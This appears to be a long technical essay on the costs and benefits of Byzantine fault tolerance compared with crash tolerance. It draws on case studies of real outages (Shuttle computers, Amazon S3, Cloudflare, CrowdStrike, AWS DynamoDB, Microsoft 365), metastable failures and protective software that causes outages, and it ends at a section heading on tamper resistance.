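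These results are encouraging for ordinary operation, but 100 successful runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests included a leader that crashed but not one that sent false messages, so a rewritten function could have lost some of its protection against Byzantine faults without anyone noticing.

Functions that look different may still have the same bugs. Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the versions fail independently, and they cite Knight and Leveson's finding that human programmers make related mistakes. The rewritten functions must also do the same job as the originals, so an error in the protocol itself, like Zyzzyva's, would probably remain in every version. In one test, an AI model identified the incorrect number of replies in Themis but did not correct it because that would have meant changing how the function connected to the rest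 of the program.

Some errors disappeared, however. A model rewriting the function that allowed impersonation added the missing checks, although nobody had told it about the bug. Those checks could be worth adding to every replica, even if they all run the same code.

### How much work a proof takes

If Byzantine-tolerant systems are harder to build correctly, proving them correct should take more work. Owre and colleagues give several figures for proof effort, but these vary so much with tools and experience that they are difficult to compare.

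| What the researchers verified | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Lamport and Melliar-Smith's clock algorithm | a couple of months |
| The standard algorithm for Byzantine agreement | less than a week |
| A corrected hybrid agreement algorithm | less than two weeks |
| NASA's model of a complete fault-tolerant flight computer | several person-years |
| Part of an ordinary avionics processor | about three person-years |

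Another team had called the agreement algorithm "a fairly difficult exercise". SRI found a simpler argument and, after improving its tools, could construct the proofs in under an hour.

In the NASA project, which covered a larger system, Rick Butler and Ben Di Vito proved that a set of voting computers behaves like one computer that never fails. Their model has six levels, from that ideal computer down to the management of tasks and memory, and required 781 separate proofs. They assumed that the clocks stay synchronised and that the computers receive the same sensor data. Other researchers proved these Byzantine parts separately, which took weeks or months, while connecting the levels took years. A crash-tolerant flight computer would also need much of the work of connecting levels.

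The processor tolerates no faults, yet verifying just 11 of its 209 instructions took about three person-years, much of it spent learning how to do such a project for the first time. Vogel and colleagues cite a report that another verified system took 3.7 person-years, but they do not say which faults it tolerates. None of these figures shows how much extra effort Byzantine tolerance requires.

### Comparison with crash-tolerant systems

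Crash-tolerant systems also have plenty of bugs. Apart from Agora's results, Liu and colleagues note that mature libraries like etcd still have critical bugs that take experienced engineers a long time to find and fix. The PatchyBFT experiments also happen to allow a comparison. Among rewritten functions that compiled, about 11% of those for Raft then failed functional tests, compared with 3% for HotStuff and 2% for PBFT. If Byzantine-tolerant code were simply more fragile, one would expect the reverse. But the Raft program has unusually long functions, and its tests may be better at catching mistakes.

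Bug counts also depend on which faults a system is designed to tolerate. Agora's agents could use crashes and network faults against every program, but they could also use lies, forged votes and contradictory messages against Byzantine-tolerant ones, which therefore had more ways to fail a test. A lying replica can easily break Raft, but this is not a bug because Raft is not designed to tolerate one. When the researchers removed the component that kept track of which faults each program should tolerate, the agents produced 107 reports about crash-tolerant programs, none of them genuine.

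Crash-tolerant protocols mostly run inside databases and the systems that coordinate a company's own servers, while Byzantine-tolerant ones mostly run blockchains, where a bug may let an attacker steal money. Attackers and defenders therefore have more reason to look for bugs in Byzantine-tolerant protocols, so more known bugs would not necessarily mean worse code.

A fair test would have comparable teams build crash-tolerant and Byzantine-tolerant versions of the same service, with the same time, programming language and testing budget. Researchers would count the errors that appear when replicas only crash separately from those that appear when replicas send false messages. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Vogel and colleagues set up their experiments to test which kind of system is harder to build correctly, and the 2009 tests included no crash-tolerant system.

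The existing evidence shows that Byzantine tolerance creates opportunities for error that crash tolerance lacks. Zyzzyva's flaw requires a primary that sends conflicting messages, and PBFT's collapse required replicas to reach different results when checking whether a request was genuine. Experts can miss such errors for years. There is not enough evidence to conclude that a typical Byzantine-tolerant program has more errors overall, or to estimate how many more.

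The consequences of an error also matter when choosing between the two. Zyzzyva's flaw appears only when a replica sends false messages, and Raft is not safe then either. Zyzzyva's users would have run an extra replica without getting all the protection they expected, but they would be no less safe in that case than with Raft. The malformed requests that stopped PBFT are a more serious objection, because they made a service unavailable when every replica was working.

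## What crash-tolerant systems lose when a faulty part keeps running

Raft and similar protocols assume that a faulty part stops sending messages. A part that keeps running and sends out inconsistent information breaks this assumption, even without an attacker. On the Space Shuttle, one cracked diode made all four main computers disagree.

### One signal, two readings

Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 by low and high voltages, and each receiver has a threshold somewhere between the two. In his 2010 talk *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll explains that the exact threshold depends on manufacturing tolerances, temperature and power supply, so one receiver may read a voltage in the middle as 0 and another as 1. Both receivers are working, but they now have different data. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) treats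 this difference between observers as the defining feature of a Byzantine fault.

On May 13, 2008, while a Shuttle was being fueled for mission STS-124, one of its four computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting, the last two computers also began to disagree. NASA's *Test Stories* traces this to a box that relayed data to all four. A crack all the way through a diode in the box made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened some of the bits the box sent. The computer with the least sensitive receiver lost those bits first, and the others followed as the crack widened.

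None of the Shuttle's four computers was faulty, and four are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. But according to NASA, the Shuttle's redundancy management was not designed correctly to handle such a fault. About 25 years earlier, a technician in a laboratory had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable, and the reflected signals split the four computers two against two.

A faulty part's timing can also be marginal. Researchers fired heavy ions at a controller chip for TTP/C, a network designed for cars and also used in aerospace. The faulty chip sometimes transmitted slightly too early, so chips with fast clocks accepted the message and chips with slow clocks rejected it. TTP/C's clock synchronisation could tolerate this, but another protective layer, which keeps a common list of working members, stopped chips that disagreed about the message from communicating with each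 other. The smaller group was then supposed to shut down. If the faulty chip was in the larger group, or rejoined later, it could split the network again, and in several tests the whole system failed.

These cases show that such faults happen, but they were collected because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often. Driscoll argues that designers can't estimate this from experience either. A designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. By the rule used earlier for flight hours, a designer who has seen no fault in 5,000 hours can rule out only rates above about one per 1,700 hours, but safety-critical systems typically have to fail less than once in ten million to a billion hours.

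### Amazon S3, July 2008

Amazon S3, which stores files for other companies, was largely unusable on July 20, 2008, for about eight hours in the United States and somewhat less in Europe. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) explains that S3's servers used a *gossip protocol*, in which each server passes on what it has heard about the state of the others. The protocol was partly a protective layer, because it let S3 route requests around failed servers. Two servers had to finish gossiping before one would send the other a customer's request.

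That morning, a few gossip messages each had a single wrong bit. The messages were still readable, but the information in them was false, and it spread. Soon many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping. Engineers reduced the load in stages, but this had no effect. It took them an hour to find that the servers were having trouble communicating. They eventually stopped all communication between servers, erased the shared state and started again. Just restoring the internal connections took more than three hours.

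A Byzantine-tolerant protocol would probably have helped, but so would an ordinary checksum, which is far simpler. PBFT replicas authenticate their messages, so a bit that flips on the way makes the authentication fail. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data, and the receiver would detect the same error by recalculating it. Amazon already used checksums on customers' files, but it added them to these messages only after the outage.

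The report does not specify where the bit flipped. If it flipped in a server's memory before the server calculated the checksum, the checksum would have matched the false information. In that case, the servers could have guarded against the error by accepting information only when f + 1 others had observed it independently. Running PBFT among all the servers would have been a poor alternative because 1,000 servers need about two million messages to agree on one update.

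The same weakness affects much smaller systems. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes a backup process that copies corrupted data from its partner, takes over when the partner fails, and soon fails as well. The article recommends putting less information in each message so there is less to corrupt.

### Cloudflare, November 2020

Cloudflare runs a large network that carries traffic for other companies' websites. On November 2, 2020, its dashboard and programming interface (API) had serious problems for six hours and 33 minutes. At worst a quarter of API queries failed, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. Two of its staff, Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, give this sequence:

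1. A network switch partly failed. It dropped some traffic but stayed up, so the servers connected to it did not move all their traffic to its partner.
2. Because of this, replica 1 of a cluster running etcd, a small database based on Raft, could not reliably reach replica 3, the leader. Replica 2 could still reach both.
3. Replica 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while replica 2 voted for replica 3. Elections block writing, so the cluster became read-only.
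4. Two larger databases could no longer report through etcd that their main copies were healthy. Management software therefore promoted a spare in each, which was a false trip.
5. A defect in that software forced it to rebuild all the other copies after a promotion. One of the databases handled logins, and its new main copy was overloaded until a rebuild finished.

The switch recovered after six minutes, and the rebuild took most of the remaining time.

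Despite the title, this was probably an *omission fault*, in which messages go missing, and not a Byzantine fault, because no replica sent false information. Other engineers made this correction and said that systems can tolerate omission faults without Byzantine protocols. Both points are accepted in a postscript.

PBFT would probably have kept its leader, because a single backup cannot force a view change. A *pre-vote* can give Raft the same protection. Before starting an election, a replica checks with the others whether it could win, and they reject the request if they have recently received messages from the leader. Kubernetes' *Announcing etcd 3.4* (2019), published more than a year before the outage, lists pre-vote among that version's features. Lianza and Snook do not say whether their cluster used it.

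Pre-vote can itself stop a cluster. Suppose that one of five replicas has crashed and the leader has lost contact with all the others except replica 2. The leader cannot commit anything without a majority. The remaining two replicas try to start an election but need a third vote, and replica 2 rejects their requests because it still receives messages from the leader. The remedy is another rule, which requires a leader to step down if it loses contact with a majority.

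Neither PBFT nor pre-vote would have corrected the defect that turned a six-minute problem into a six-hour one, although either might have kept the defect from having an effect that day. Lianza and Snook think that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to implement or debug. Cloudflare has since acted on a similar view. Larisch, Halley and Leite's *Introducing Meerkat* describes a system, still experimental in 2026, in which any replica can get a request agreed on, so one bad link or a slow leader does not stop the others. It needs only 2f + 1 replicas and, like Raft, does not handle Byzantine faults.

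### Processors that calculate wrongly

Some processors have defects that make them return a wrong result for certain calculations without reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. Raft offers little protection against it, because the replicas agree on the requests and never compare results. If the leader adds $50 to $100 and gets $140, it tells the customer $140. In PBFT, the customer's computer waits for matching answers from two replicas, so it won't accept a wrong answer that only one replica gives.

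The value of that depends on how common such defects are. Serafini (2010), in *Efficient and Low-Cost Fault Tolerance for Web-Scale Systems*, calls Byzantine faults very rare in large web services. Zahdeh (2015), in *Eventual Fault Recovery Strategies for Byzantine Failures*, agrees that they are relatively rare but warns that a single bad machine can spread errors through much of a system.

A defect that few machines have may still occur many times across a large company. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine in 10,000 has such a defect. A company with 100,000 groups of three replicas would then have about 30 groups that contain a defective machine. Most of these might produce a few wrong records and no outage, so a company that counted only outages would miss them and would have to test its processors to find them.

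### What the cheaper protections miss

Checksums add the least overhead of any protection, but what they catch depends heavily on where they are calculated. On June 20, 2008, a month before the gossip failure, a single load balancer (a machine that distributes requests among servers) corrupted files passing through S3. Data Center Knowledge reports that the corruption affected customers who used checksums to verify their data. Checking each network link separately can miss corruption inside a machine between two links. An *end-to-end* check, in which the sender calculates the checksum and the final recipient verifies it, covers the whole route.

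A checksum calculated from a wrong result will match that result, so the check will pass. An old balance still matches its old checksum, and a faulty machine can send two different balances, each with a correct checksum.

Marginal voltages can also defeat checksums. For example, a message might contain three bits, 0, 0 and x, followed by a check bit that should equal x. If both x and the check bit arrive at a middle voltage, one receiver may read both as 0 and another may read both as 1. The check then passes at both receivers, even though their data differ. Real checksums are longer, so more bits have to be read consistently, but Pike (2009), in *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes*, points out that they can fail the same way. In a later paper, Pike argues that if marginal signals are the main kind of fault, the usual estimates of how many errors checksums catch may be too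 optimistic.

A *self-checking pair* is two processors that do the same work and stop transmitting if their results differ, which turns most wrong results into something close to a crash. Driscoll prefers this to having computers vote one another out, because a Byzantine fault can cause healthy computers to exclude each other. The Boeing 777 uses self-checking pairs. A pair cannot detect a bug that both processors share, and a comparison made before transmission cannot detect a transmitter fault that weakens the signal afterwards.

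Other protections change the agreement protocol. XFT (cross fault tolerance) uses 2f + 1 replicas, as Raft does. It stays safe through any network fault unless some replicas are Byzantine, in which case a majority must be correct and able to reach each other in time. With three replicas, it is therefore unsafe when one is Byzantine and another is down or cut off.

That may be a good tradeoff for accidental faults. If each replica is independently Byzantine for one hour in 100,000 and unreachable for one hour in 1,000, Raft with three replicas is exposed to a Byzantine fault about 0.003% of the time. XFT is exposed about 500 times less. This calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, because someone who controls one replica can flood the network connection of another.

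Designers can also allow for more crashes than Byzantine faults. If a system must survive t faults, of which at most b are Byzantine, the overlap argument that gave PBFT's 3f + 1 gives a minimum of 2t + b + 1 replicas. Surviving three faults with at most one Byzantine takes eight replicas, compared with seven for Raft and ten for PBFT. Serafini's protocol, Scrooge, uses this minimum number of replicas for one Byzantine fault and any number of crashes, and stays fast when some replicas do not respond. It is not guaranteed to survive two Byzantine faults at once, which a bug shared by all the replicas could easily cause.

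Another approach gives each replica a small trusted component, such as a log that can only grow, so that the replica cannot send different histories to different recipients. Zahdeh cites a design that needs only 2f + 1 replicas for this reason. The guarantee no longer holds if the trusted component is faulty.

Replicas in Zahdeh's own system answer immediately rather than trying to hide faults. They check signed evidence against each other in the background and undo any updates that turn out to be faulty. The checking works even if only one replica is correct, though the system relies on a trusted part to put requests in order. Until a faulty update is undone, customers may see a wrong balance. Such temporary errors may be tolerable for a shopping basket, but a bank cannot undo a cash withdrawal after the customer has left.

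### When full Byzantine tolerance is worth its cost

The clearest case is a service whose operators do not trust each other. If several banks each run a replica of a shared ledger, any of them might profit from showing different histories to different partners, and no checksum or trusted administrator can establish which history is correct. In 2008 Clement and colleagues wrote that Byzantine tolerance for data centres was "on the verge of becoming a practical reality". But MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024) described it as not widely used and said that people relied on preventing and detecting intrusions instead. The exceptions were systems like Bitcoin, where participants may be malicious, and IBM's Hyperledger, which uses PBFT. Even there the code needs careful checking. *Beyond the Whitepaper* (Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin, 2024) reports logic errors and cryptographic vulnerabilities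 in real implementations.

When one company owns every replica, a likely intrusion is a good reason to use Byzantine fault tolerance, which handles replicas that keep running while faulty, only if the replicas share neither bugs nor an administrator's password. Otherwise, an intruder could get into all of them the same way.

For an ordinary web service that needs to guard only against accidents, a Byzantine-tolerant replacement would have to prevent more downtime than its own bugs and false view changes add. Only outages that simpler measures would leave should count in its favour, which excludes outages like the one at S3 if checksums would have prevented them. The downtime left to prevent may be small, since an eight-hour outage every ten years averages about 50 minutes a year.

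Aircraft and spacecraft have much stricter targets. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a marginal signal that defeats its voting once in a hundred million hours causes failures at ten times the allowed rate. This is why Driscoll considers it nearly impossible to build a highly dependable system without Byzantine tolerance. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues note in *IGOR* that spacecraft and aircraft commonly use Byzantine tolerance, but that the replicas must agree on sensor readings before they calculate anything, and this delay makes the controls less precise.

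## Monitoring, security and recovery software that causes outages

Few companies run Byzantine-tolerant protocols, but almost every large computer system has software that monitors it, defends it against attackers or repairs it automatically. This software usually reaches every machine, and it can often block a request, delete a setting or take a server out of service without human approval. From 2024 to 2026, mistakes in such software caused or prolonged several very large outages, and most of the operators published detailed accounts.

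### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at hospitals, airlines and many other organisations. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*).

CrowdStrike installs a program called a *sensor* on each computer it protects. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing, and can block an attack in progress. But an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

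Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions of the sensor, so between versions it sends out *channel files*, which describe suspicious activity for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for attacks that misuse certain channels between Windows programs. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
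2. For months this did no harm. Every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. The next time Windows reported activity of this type, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

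Restarting often did not help. The sensor loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early, and a computer that still had the faulty file could crash again before downloading a corrected one. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

The file had passed several checks. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern that matched any value. A program called the Content Validator compared the new file with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and accepted it. The validator and the people who wrote the pattern relied on the same wrong definition, so their agreement was no more informative than that of two programs making the same mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Microsoft's hardware laboratory certifies each version of the sensor, but with the channel files that exist at the time, so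 it could not have tested this one, which came months later. CrowdStrike then released the file without a staged rollout.

The error was ordinary, and a *bounds check*, which compares the requested position with the length of the list before reading, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one within a week. The damage was large because the code ran in the kernel of millions of computers and received new instructions almost at once.

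### Cloudflare's bot filter

A security program outside the kernel can do similar damage if all traffic has to pass through it. Cloudflare scores every request to its customers' websites on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a list of traits, or *features*, from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes.

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed permissions in the database that produces this file, to make the database more secure and reliable. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicates. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model normally used about 60 features, but the new file had more than 200. The traffic software had a limit of 200 features to control its memory use. It treated exceeding that limit as a fatal error, and visitors got error pages.

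An older version of the traffic software gave every request a score of zero instead of returning error pages. Customers still using it who had rules against bots blocked human visitors too, while those without such rules noticed no problem.

Only part of the database had changed at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' equipment, went down too. That turned out to be a coincidence. Debugging tools, which add information to every unexpected error, used so much processing power that they slowed the network further. It took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again.

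Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change tactics quickly, which is also why CrowdStrike sends out channel files. Slower distribution would give engineers more time to notice a bad file but would also delay defenses against new tactics.

### OpenAI's telemetry service

A monitor can cause an outage without blocking anything, by sending too many requests. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of computers managed by Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines. A cluster's *control plane* makes these assignments, and its *data plane* runs the programs, such as AI models.

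On December 11, 2024, OpenAI introduced a telemetry service across all its clusters to improve reliability by collecting detailed measurements of their control planes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that every machine in a cluster then began sending requests to the control plane, and that each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load is proportional to the square of that number, so a cluster of 3,000 machines would put 900 times as much load on its control plane as a test cluster of 100. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster and found no problem. Its engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service itself would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

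The data plane was supposed to keep running without the control plane. But programs found each other through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses, and DNS inside the clusters depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses for about 20 minutes, so everything seemed to work while the rollout continued. When the copies expired, all the machines requested new addresses at once, which added to the load.

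Engineers received an alert at 3:13 pm and identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice. They needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, but the control plane was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added capacity until they could reach it. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after they found the cause.

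### Automatic recovery at AWS

An Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and recovery software was involved throughout. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. DynamoDB has a huge number of servers, and AWS automatically updates their DNS records, partly so that traffic avoids failed hardware. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

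AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a race between two of these copies, here called A and B:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. B applied the latest one quickly and started a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
3. A reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped this.
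4. B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The main address no longer led to any server.
5. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

A single Enactor could not have raced against another copy, so this was an induced failure of redundancy. But if the only Enactor had stopped, the addresses would gradually have gone out of date as servers failed, which is the problem the other two copies were meant to solve.

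Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but about four-fifths of the outage remained. EC2, which rents out virtual computers, has a management program that must regularly renew a *lease* on each physical server before it can start new virtual computers there. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When the program tried to renew them all, the work took so long that attempts timed out and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the program's machines to clear the queues.

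EC2 then fell behind in sending network settings to new virtual machines. AWS's load balancers started using some of these machines before their settings had arrived. Health checks failed even though the machines were healthy, and the load balancers repeatedly removed them and put them back. This slowed the health checks and set off an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. These were false trips, like those on AFTI, where healthy flight computers excluded each other. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, which ended the connection errors.

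A smaller failure that night locked legitimate customers out of AWS's support website. The website had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass its account-checking system if that system did not respond. However, the system returned invalid responses. This resembled a Byzantine fault, in which a component can behave incorrectly while still running, rather than a crash fault, in which it stops.

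SentinelOne, a security company that competes with CrowdStrike, had an outage on May 29, 2025, that also started with an automatic repair. The company was replacing its old system for managing network settings, but that system was still running when the creation of a new account triggered it (SentinelOne, 2025). The old system compared the current network routes with its own records, wrongly flagged them as needing correction, and replaced them with an empty list. Engineers took about six and a half hours to restore the routes, partly because they had to do some of the work by hand.

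Customers could not log in to see alerts or manage their protection, but SentinelOne says the software on their computers kept running and blocking attacks without the connection. SentinelOne had a commercial reason to stress this, because CrowdStrike's outage ten months earlier had made customers' computers unusable.

### Metastable failure

EC2's trouble with leases continued after DynamoDB had recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for a failure in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone, because a *sustaining effect* keeps creating extra work or reducing capacity. Bronson and colleagues describe the root cause as often being "features that improve the efficiency or reliability of the system", in a passage quoted by Tanglao (2022) in *Metastable Failures in Distributed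 Systems*.

Retries are the usual example. If a request gets no answer within a certain time, the client sends it again, which works well when a message is lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a simple calculation for a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. If a brief problem slows the service down and every client retries once, it receives 560 requests a second, so it stays overloaded after the problem has gone.

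That service was already near its limit, but spare capacity is not enough to prevent metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The server queues up to 150 requests and rejects new ones when the queue is full.

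In the simulation, the load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then drops back to 5. The server never recovers in the remaining half hour, although it has twice the capacity it needs. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the clients have given up by the time the server reaches their requests. It processes them anyway, and almost none of this work is useful. Each original request becomes up to six, which brings the load to as much as

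5 × (1 + 5) = 30 requests a second

or three times what the server can handle. If every attempt times out, the queue can shrink only when the number of original requests falls below 10/6, or about 1.7 a second. Someone would have to turn away two-thirds of the normal traffic or empty the queue.

When Isaacs and colleagues reduced the queue limit to 35, the server recovered by itself. A full queue took 3.5 seconds to clear, so answers arrived before clients gave up, and the server completed requests faster than new ones arrived. The longer queue would have handled a short surge without rejecting requests, but it made a long surge much worse.

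*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) points out that the trigger and the sustaining effect can each add work or remove capacity. At AWS, the repeated attempts to renew leases added work, and the health checks removed capacity. Isaacs and colleagues also name an OpenAI outage as a recent example of a metastable failure. If they mean the one in December 2024, it is a borderline case, because the telemetry service that triggered it kept running until engineers managed to remove it.

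### The November 2026 outages

After a series of outages in November 2026, American officials and security experts blamed a rush to install *patches*, updates that correct security flaws. AI tools had made such flaws much easier to find. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys cited in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In October, researchers using AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the patches or take vulnerable systems offline until they could.

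The largest outage was at Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software. It began on November 12 and lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their email. The defect appeared only when reduced capacity, extra traffic from Microsoft Teams and the daily peak in North America coincided.

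ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that the defect came from an earlier fix to these servers. Microsoft had rolled out the fix gradually from July, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe. The extra Teams traffic came from a routine failover between two gateway systems that Microsoft keeps separate for reliability.

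Automatic recovery then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to the others, which made them more likely to fail. With 14% of capacity already out of service, the remaining servers each had about 16% more work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. If all the traffic had moved to the last fifth, each of those servers would have had five times its usual load. Barriers that should have contained the failure within one group of servers did not work, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers that came back.

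Each server needed a five-step repair with two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites one consultancy's estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

The other operators said much less. The table combines the causes reported in Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*.

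| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | network malfunction after a router replacement |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | software bug affecting internal hardware |
| United Airlines | November 16 | system outage |
| Apple | November 17 | internal update |
| Marriott | November 17 | technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | scheduled routine maintenance |

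The FAA malfunction stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a router only as the main suspected cause, while President Trump blamed "very old equipment".

The evidence linking an outage to patching is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back as expected after patches for the PHP flaws. The NSA mentioned only maintenance. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that several patches at once had caused the outage.

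The claim that rushed patching caused the whole series of outages is an inference. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said the outages seemed to result from pressure to fix flaws quickly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, explained that this could happen because emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full testing cycle, and change parts that everything else depends on. But Clayton told a House committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related.

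Microsoft's findings fit this explanation poorly. It said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and its final report also ruled out AI tools as a cause. The fix went out over several weeks and then ran for three months, so it was not rushed. Microsoft also traced the defect to a network capacity upgrade, which suggests that the fix was not a security patch. Replacing a router is not obviously patching either, and JPMorgan's explanation could cover almost any kind of software error. Rushed patching may well have caused some of the disruption that autumn, but the evidence supports this for only one or two of the named outages.

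A patch is worth installing quickly if the attacks it prevents would do more harm than the outages it causes. About 1.4% of the flaws that became public in 2026 (1,363 of about 100,000) were known to have been used in attacks. This low share may be a reason to patch most flaws more slowly, but it is low partly because organisations install patches and because some attacks remain undiscovered.

### How many outages start in protective software

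Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from large and small companies, found 21 failures that were clearly or plausibly metastable, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable, and retries helped sustain all four.

So recovery code prolonged at least 27% of AWS's worst outages. Because there were only 15 outages, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, even if they were a fair sample. The share of *all* incidents is much lower, since Huang and colleagues found so few cases among hundreds of reports. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastability a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common one in widely reported cloud outages. This makes sense if the failures are hard to stop once they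 begin. In Huang and colleagues' study, the outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

None of these figures gives the share of outages that start in protective code. Huang and colleagues attribute about 45% of the triggers to engineers' errors, such as faulty settings and hidden bugs, but do not separate protective software from the rest. A count of metastable failures would not give the share either, because retries usually prolong an outage that something else started, and because the count would leave out CrowdStrike's crash, which needed no sustaining effect. A direct estimate would require going through a complete set of incidents and recording whether the code that failed first did the main work or protected it. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify, such as AWS's DNS automation, which both adds capacity and routes around failures.

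Like accident reports, public incident reports omit almost everything that protective software prevents. Isaacs and colleagues say that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms stop or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The claim is plausible, but they give no figures, and several of them work for AWS, whose systems they are describing. Security companies can count the attacks they block, but these counts overstate the benefit because some of the attacks would have failed anyway or been stopped by another defence.

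A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose that one request in 1,000 fails at random and that a retry has the same, independent chance of failing. Without retries, a service would lose 0.1% of its requests, equivalent to almost nine hours of complete outage a year. One retry would reduce this to about half a minute. If retries also caused one ten-hour outage every ten years, they would add an average of one hour a year, so they would prevent almost nine times as many failed requests as they caused. But a person whose request fails once can usually try again, while a ten-hour outage can force hospitals to cancel operations. If a failed request during the long outage does nine times as much harm as a scattered one, retries do more harm than they prevent.

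## Tamper resistance that locks out legitimate users

*Tamper resistance* means measures that make unauthorised changes to a device or its data difficult, detectable or self-defeating. Most of these measures depend on a check. A browser loads an add-on only if it has a valid signature, and a laptop unlocks its disk only if its startup software appears unchanged.

If a tamper check fails, the device stops, whatever the reason. An attacker may have altered something, but the owner may also have lost a key or let a certificate expire, a sensor may have given a false alarm, or the checking program may have a bug. A lock can cause an outage even when it works as designed, unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, which caused one by crashing.

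Designers can choose what happens when a check cannot finish. A *fail-closed* lock stops everything. A *fail-open* lock avoids the outage by letting everything through, but then an attacker can get in by breaking the check.

### Slack's DNSSEC outage

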